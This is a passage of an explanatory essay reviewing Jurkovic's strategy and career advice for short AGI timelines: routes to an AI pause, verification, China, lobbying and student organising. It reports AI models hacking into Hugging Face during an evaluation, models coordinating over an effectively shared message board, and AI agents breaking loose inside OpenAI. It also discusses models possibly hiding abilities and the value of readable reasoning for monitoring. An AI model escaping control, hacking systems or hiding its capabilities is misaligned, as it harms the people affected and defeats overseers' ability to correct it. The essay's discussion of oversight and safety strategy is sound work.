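The window runs from May to November 2027. Jurkovic bases the first premise mainly on METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues now all expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless there is a slowdown, but the same assessment was also the biggest influence on them. The second premise is only that a company may fail. The AI Futures Project goes further and says companies are not on track to succeed.

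The third premise is the most debatable. If automating research takes until 2029, a pause in 2027 may come too early to do much good. Jurkovic doesn't need to be certain of the early date, because people would have time to try other things if progress turned out slower. That reasoning is sensible as long as a failed campaign in 2027 doesn't make a later one harder. But politicians and company leaders who are told there is a year left may not listen the second time if there turns out to be more.

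The premise also assumes that people would use the extra time well. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes concrete ideas from Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic. He would like much better interpretability (methods for understanding what happens inside a model), well-practiced outside auditors, external investigations of individual incidents, and a large effort to automate alignment research. Some of these could show results within months, while others look likely to take many years.

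Thomas was explaining why he had signed an open letter about pacing frontier AI development. The letter calls for developing the ability to slow down later. Dean Ball, who also signed it, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Jurkovic goes further than the letter and wants companies to slow down sharply within a year.

### Three routes to a slowdown

His first route is lab advocacy, or persuading AI companies to pace or pause development without government involvement. Advocates can quote the companies' own promises, as Senator Bernie Sanders did in a letter that *The Pacing of the Frontier* reproduces. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling if its abilities outran its safety procedures, and in 2025 both Meta and OpenAI promised to stop development in certain critical conditions. But when OpenAI decided that its Astra model had reached the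 "critical" threshold, it locked the model down, took some extra precautions, and still planned to release it soon. Antitrust law may be another obstacle if rival companies agree to slow down together. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond suggests an industry consortium that could fund outside verification and enforce coordinated delays, but it would need narrow antitrust exemptions from the government.

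The second route is California, where advocates would seek a law or an executive order imposing aggressive pacing or a pause. A commenter objected that companies might move their headquarters and staff out of the state, or refuse to offer their models to Californians. Jurkovic replied that this would be extremely damaging for them. A company that suddenly couldn't have employees doing AI research in California would probably lose months of progress and many of its staff, and refusing to serve the state would lose it customers and could be a public relations disaster. This is a good partial answer, because months of lost progress are much of what he wants. But a company that sees the law coming could start moving early and lose less, and once it has left, California would have little power over its research.

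The third route is federal, and Jurkovic recommends it only if an incident roughly ten times as severe as the Hugging Face one occurs in the next six months. In that case, he thinks advocates should press Congress or the Trump administration to respond with aggressive pacing or a pause. In the Hugging Face incident, in July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked into the company during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI detected only afterwards that models it had been training for months had access to what was effectively a shared message board. Jurkovic's 60% forecast for a record cyberattack makes a sufficiently severe incident fairly likely, though the forecast covers a period about six weeks longer. A record attack would surely be severe enough if AI agents carried it out, but the forecast doesn't require that they do.

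In his quick take on "crunch time", Jurkovic expects incidents to bring sudden waves of pressure on the companies, which could do a lot of good or a lot of harm depending on what people ask for. He thinks a small number of people may decide what happens within days or weeks, and that anyone with a concrete proposal ready for upholding a slowdown will have immense influence. He made the same point about nationalisation plans in 2024, and it holds even if his dates are wrong.

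He is more tentative about blocking new data centres. He thinks it could slow frontier training runs considerably if Claude's estimate is correct that 50 to 70% of the compute in today's runs came online in the last 12 months. He says this isn't quite his area, and an AI model's estimate is weak support for a campaign.

### The technical work, and practising first

Companies that agree to slow down need to know whether the others are slowing down too. Jurkovic therefore wants outside organisations to lay the "technical foundations for a pause" by measuring how fast AI is progressing, how far companies have automated their research, and how they allocate their compute. Watching releases wouldn't be enough, because a company could stop its big training runs and still move its chips to experiments that improve the next model.

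He also wants outsiders embedded in the companies to investigate incidents, misalignment, loss of control, and abilities that models may be hiding. The events around the Hugging Face hack show why outside investigators are needed. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, the company only partly disclosed this at the end of July, and outsiders learned in August that it was much worse than the first announcements implied. Jurkovic asks people at the companies to give outside assessors as much access and staff time as they need. His employer carries out these kinds of assessment, so he has a stake in them as well as experience.

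He still wants some people working on alignment and control in case superintelligence arrives soon, especially for the first AI systems that do research by themselves. If those systems are untrustworthy, their safety research is too. He also wants efforts to make companies more willing to make sacrifices for safety, such as devoting 25% of their compute to it rather than 0.1%. Another sacrifice is keeping models' written reasoning readable so that humans can monitor it, even if a less readable method would make the models more capable.

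Jurkovic argues for practising before a pause in his post *We urgently need to practice before we can pause* and in his quick take on crunch time. The quick take responds to people who would save a pause for the most dangerous moment because they think the world can pause only once and would waste the chance by using it early. Jurkovic regards pausing and pacing as a loose set of actions that people can practise, most of which get easier with precedent. He thinks companies should start with small versions of these actions now, and verify to each other and the rest of the world that they are doing so.

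Anthropic is about to try something of this kind. In an essay of 30 November, Dario Amodei committed the company to an experimental 14-day waiting period between developing a new model and using it for AI research. Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project estimates that keeping this up throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. That is very little, but he adds that the waiting period is good practice. For Jurkovic's purposes, the experiment is worth much more if an outsider can confirm that nobody at Anthropic used the model early.

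### China, and whether to stop alone

A pause in the United States would not bind China. When a commenter asked about ways to verify what computer chips are doing, Jurkovic said such hardware checks matter most for extending a US pause to the rest of the world. One example is confirming that a chip is only running finished models and isn't training new ones. He thinks getting to a US pause in the first place is mostly doable if outside evaluators get the kind of access to AI companies that they have already had.

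He may be too optimistic about the first step. He says a pause needs outsiders to measure three things, including how a company divides its compute between safety and capabilities. The best precedent is METR's assessment of Anthropic, and Anthropic dropped the planned check on that division. Anthropic also volunteered for the assessment, whereas a company under a pause it dislikes has more to hide. On the second step, better hardware checks would let China and the United States trust an agreement but wouldn't give China a reason to sign one.

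Amodei makes the China objection in his essay, which isn't a reply to Jurkovic. He calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He does favour slowing down, and proposes a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland reports that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians from the AI Futures Project's own model, with high uncertainty. Delaying one large training run by six weeks while research continues would gain only two or three days.

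The AI Futures Project disagrees with Amodei on pausing. It would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down. The group thinks that making the risk very small takes many years of slowdown, and the US lead is far shorter than that. So a US pause is mainly useful for getting a deal, and its value depends on how China reacts within the first few months. Amodei's objection is strongest if China uses those months to catch up. But someone who shares Jurkovic's estimate of the danger could accept that loss, because there is little benefit in being first to build a superintelligence that nobody can control.

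A related dispute is whether one company should stop by itself. The blogger Scott Alexander attacked campaigns built mainly on what he calls SURA, "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes him in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, but says that Alexander still supports a global pause and that the practical differences between the two sides are smaller than they look. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) replies that Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea. Irving defends a pause in which a company stops training more capable models, moves the training staff to alignment and products, and resumes if nobody follows. The company can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than agreeing on a definition with rivals.

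They also disagree about which commitment is easiest to ask of companies. Irving disputes the seemingly obvious view that a company would sooner promise to stop if others do than stop alone. Irving's reason is that a conditional promise commits a company to act later on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing, which companies rarely do.

Both men wrote before Jurkovic's post of 13 November, but their disagreement matters for his first route because lab advocates have to decide what to request. Irving's version fits well with starting small, since a company can reverse it and learn from it. The outside measurements Jurkovic wants would also help with the conditional version by making it clearer whether a rival has really stopped.

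## What does he advise people to do with their careers?

Jurkovic bases his career advice on the idea, from *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, that the only things worth doing are those that have to happen before AGI, because AGI can do the rest. If AGI is three years away, he advises people to change or speed up plans they made for a 20-year career. The post lists "robustly good actions" for doing this.

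Jurkovic's first suggestion is to join one of the few places that will have leverage over what happens. He tells readers to pick who they want to work for and work out what they still need to get hired there. His list of important players includes the leaders of the AI companies, safety researchers and the US government. He leaves out "The AI Safety Community" because he thought outsiders without money, connections or standing would have little influence. His second choice is to advise the people who do have influence. Many of them will want to hear from someone who has visibly thought a lot about AGI, and he suggests readers ask themselves whether they are the person those people would think to call first.

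He also wants people to write down what they plan to do by the end of each year, and to "speedrun everything" by skipping intermediate steps. Someone who plans to spend a year at an irrelevant machine learning company for the credentials should consider applying to the AGI company now. This is good advice on almost any timeline, since a rejection does little harm, but it's weaker when the intermediate step teaches a skill the job needs.

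He expected the government to lock down the AI companies, so he advises people to protect their chances of getting a security clearance by avoiding drugs, debt and shady company, and by cutting down on unnecessary foreign contacts. The lockdown hasn't happened, but most of these precautions have little downside. Cutting down on foreign contacts could hinder anyone who wants to help bring other countries into a slowdown, though he would presumably count those contacts as necessary.

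He suggests investing with short timelines in mind and keeping money available for chances to steer events during takeoff. In a LessWrong discussion of the same question, one commenter argued that donating to groups trying to slow AI, such as PauseAI, does more good than buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. The reply was that investing now to donate more later is also reasonable, as long as something ensures the donation happens.

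Jurkovic warns against suddenly working many more hours, because people will need to be in good shape deep into takeoff. He also recommends imagining possible futures, mainly because people panic less when events resemble something they have already thought through.

### A rule for researchers outside the companies

Jurkovic tells outside researchers to multiply the importance of a research direction by the probability that a company will use the work. A quick way to guess this probability is to ask whether employees will share the research on their company's Slack.

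In an invented example, a researcher is choosing between two projects, with importance measured in arbitrary units. Project A is a theory of how neural networks acquire goals, with an importance of 100 and a 1% chance that a company uses it. Project B is a tool that flags suspicious commands from coding agents, with an importance of 10 and a 30% chance that a company uses it. Multiplying importance by chance gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 3, so the researcher should build the tool unless they can raise A's chance above 3%, perhaps by finding a collaborator inside a company. Jurkovic also expected outsiders to lose nearly all their influence once strict government oversight began, so a project that finished after that would score close to zero however important it was.

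The rule leaves out whether the company would have done the work anyway. Companies are most likely to adopt things they already want, and they may well build those themselves. If there is an 80% chance that the company would soon have made its own version of B, B's score falls to 0.6, which is below A's score if nobody else is working on A. The rule also leaves out research that matters because of who reads it. METR's assessment of Anthropic changed many people's forecasts, including Jurkovic's, and no company had to adopt anything.

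### What he has added since

By late 2026 Jurkovic was telling researchers to treat each project of several months as probably one of their last before AI automates that kind of work. He also thinks now is an especially good time to contact smart friends individually and encourage them to switch to AI safety. If the window for a slowdown is as short as he believes, this works best for friends who already have a relevant skill, such as lobbying, because someone who needs six months to retrain and find a job will miss much of the window.

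He often meets people who don't want to move to the San Francisco Bay Area or Washington, DC. He advises them to think of spending 2027 and 2028 there as a long work trip, since those may be the highest-stakes years in history and they can move back afterwards. He allows three exceptions. People who are only willing to move there once might wait until they are surer that the critical period has begun. Those who think they will probably die within a year may want to spend that time with loved ones elsewhere. And some people might dislike both places so much that the lost productivity outweighs the benefit, though he finds this hard to imagine. Being able to move back is a point in favour of going, but living there is much more useful to someone who has a job or contacts in the area.

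In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic claims that most nontechnical people in AI safety are not pursuing strategies likely to produce results within 6 to 12 months. He thinks they should probably switch to lobbying for a slowdown. In 2024 he had told people to join the institutions that matter, whereas much of this lobbying puts pressure on them from outside.

His suggestion to lobby in California may not produce results in time either. In *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, Moses (2026) describes being surprised by Jurkovic's figure of only 15 full-time-equivalent people working on AI safety legislation in California, and looking into joining them. California bills usually take effect the following January. Faster action requires an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote, or else a budget measure, an executive order or emergency powers. Moses concludes that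 this makes passing a new law in time much harder but not impossible. An executive order may be more realistic, since Governor Gavin Newsom issued one in September asking for recommendations on kill switches and auditors embedded in companies.

Vael Gates, who used to work full-time in grassroots advocacy, agrees that there is probably little time to act and that too few people are acting. But in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) calls grassroots advocacy arguably the most underfunded area given its urgency and potential. Gates says new money needs to arrive within weeks because the work takes time. Gates's position is compatible with Jurkovic's advice if the groups press for a slowdown soon, and Jurkovic tells people interested in blocking data centres to talk to existing groups such as QuitGPT and Stop the AI Race.

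### School strikes

In *What I might do if I were a high-schooler in 2027*, Jurkovic (2026) writes that he would probably go on strike to demand an AI pause. He questions what today's students are being educated for, since superhuman AI might kill them before they enter the job market or might automate every job. He would sit outside a government building during school hours, or outside his school if there wasn't one nearby.

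To avoid looking like a lazy teenager skipping school, he wouldn't scroll on his phone or play video games during the strike. He would spend the time handing out flyers, talking to passers-by and reading books about AI risk. He would also make videos, which might reach far more people than the protest itself. If an indefinite strike wasn't feasible, he might organise walk-outs in which the whole class leaves at a set time. He would talk to his parents first and pay attention to his educational standing, "because timelines might be long after all". He calls the strike the first thing that came to mind and says there are probably better strategies.

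This is the riskiest of his suggestions, because the people taking the risk have had little time to build anything to fall back on. If the strike succeeds and AI development pauses, the job market will also last longer, and the strikers will need the education after all. Walk-outs and videos avoid most of that risk.

### Running a student group

Jurkovic's advice to student organisers comes from running student groups. In the comments under his post *Common mistakes in AI safety group organizing*, he defended the advice to have people do the reading during the meeting and to group them by age and by how much they know about machine learning.

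One commenter said that having to read beforehand motivates people to do it. Jurkovic replied that this hadn't been his experience with undergraduates, and that reading in front of others motivates people more. Reading together also lets everyone know that the others have read the text, which assigning it beforehand can't guarantee. He agreed with the complaint that this wastes the time of people who have already read the text, but said such people are rare in AI safety reading groups. Another objection was that a long text could take hours, but he thinks groups shouldn't assign much more than an hour of reading a week anyway.

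The objections to grouping were that age seems irrelevant, and that anyone who has read a text properly will have looked up what they didn't know. Jurkovic answered that a machine learning researcher will still understand a paper much better than an undergraduate, and that graduate students mostly prefer each other's company and don't want to be surrounded by undergraduates. A group that ignores this may lose its most experienced members, so the advice makes sense even if age doesn't affect how well people discuss a paper.

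He makes these observations as an organiser, and mostly about university groups. He is less sure about online groups, but he suggests encouraging people to keep their cameras on and notes that BlueDot has a long record of running online reading groups well.

### How people received the advice

Jurkovic says many people brought up the 2024 post when they met him, and he thinks it helped them with their career plans. When he moved his median to the end of 2029, he still endorsed the actions it recommended. A reader who rejected his premise that long timelines are unlikely called the post "fairly sane & sober" given that premise. Several later posts link to it, including *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab* (January 2025) and *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* (March 2025).

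Jurkovic's November 2026 post "sparked a lot of discussion and follow-ups", according to *Simple habbits to reduce AI risk* (Kendiukhov, 2026). That piece offers small routines to go with the strategy, such as keeping a list of tasks ready for idle AI agents. None of this shows how many people changed jobs or whether they did more good afterwards, but Moses, who was already somewhat involved in California politics, did start researching AI safety legislation there because of the post.

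One reader of the 2024 post asked why Jurkovic felt he had any agency. The reader suggested that if AGI is that close, either the outcome is already settled or one person could shift it by at most 0.1%, which is meaningless when the outcome is extinction or survival. Jurkovic replied that the outcome isn't settled, since many research areas could use more effort, policy work can absorb many more people, and advocacy was only starting. He granted that short timelines may make the problem less tractable, but they also make it more neglected, so each extra person adds a larger share of the total effort.

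For example, by his figure for California, a sixteenth full-time person would add about 7% to the effort there. That doesn't make a law 7% more likely, because the sixteenth person may have nothing useful to do. A better reply uses the reader's own number. Cutting the chance that eight billion people die by 0.1 percentage points saves eight million lives in expectation, far more than almost any career does.

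### Planning around one date

A harder objection is that people shouldn't build a career around a single median estimate. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi argues that people working to reduce existential risk put too much effort into plans that help only if AGI arrives within ten years. Jurkovic acknowledges that some plans help only if AGI arrives late, and says people should give them less weight. But by his own argument about neglected work, those plans become more attractive as others abandon them, so if everybody followed his advice, the field would be badly prepared for a late AGI.

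Forecasts still differ a lot. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance at more than 50%. Both think a serious plan is necessary either way, but the gap matters a great deal to someone choosing what to do next year.

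Suppose a two-year course starting now would triple what someone can contribute, provided they finish before such an AI arrives. The tripling is invented, and this ignores whatever they could do in the meantime. With Erdil's 20% chance that the AI arrives first, the course is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, against 1 for starting work immediately. At 50% it is still worth 1.5. The course is the worse choice only if that chance exceeds two thirds. So a median arrival date before the end of the course isn't enough reason to skip it, and how much the course teaches matters as much as the date.

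Jurkovic moved his median forecast two years later in February 2026, then earlier again by November. Someone who followed it closely could have enrolled in a two-year course in the spring and started to doubt that decision during the first year.

Most of the advice in the 2024 list is sensible whether AGI comes in 2027 or 2040. This includes applying directly for the job you want, becoming someone whom officials consult, planning by the year, staying healthy and, for those who can afford it, moving temporarily. If AGI comes late, the serious mistakes would be leaving school, giving up training that takes a few years to become useful, or putting all one's savings into AI shares. Jurkovic endorsed the list when his median was 2029, but this is only weak evidence that it suits longer timelines, since 2029 was then less than four years away.

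People can limit the damage by deciding in advance when to reconsider. Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, proposed that people seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 arrives and the situation feels basically the same as in June 2025. METR's findings already make it look unlikely that the situation will feel the same. But the proposal also addresses the problem of people postponing the rest of their lives because AGI always seems imminent. Jurkovic's year-by-year plans would be a natural place to write down what would change one's mind.
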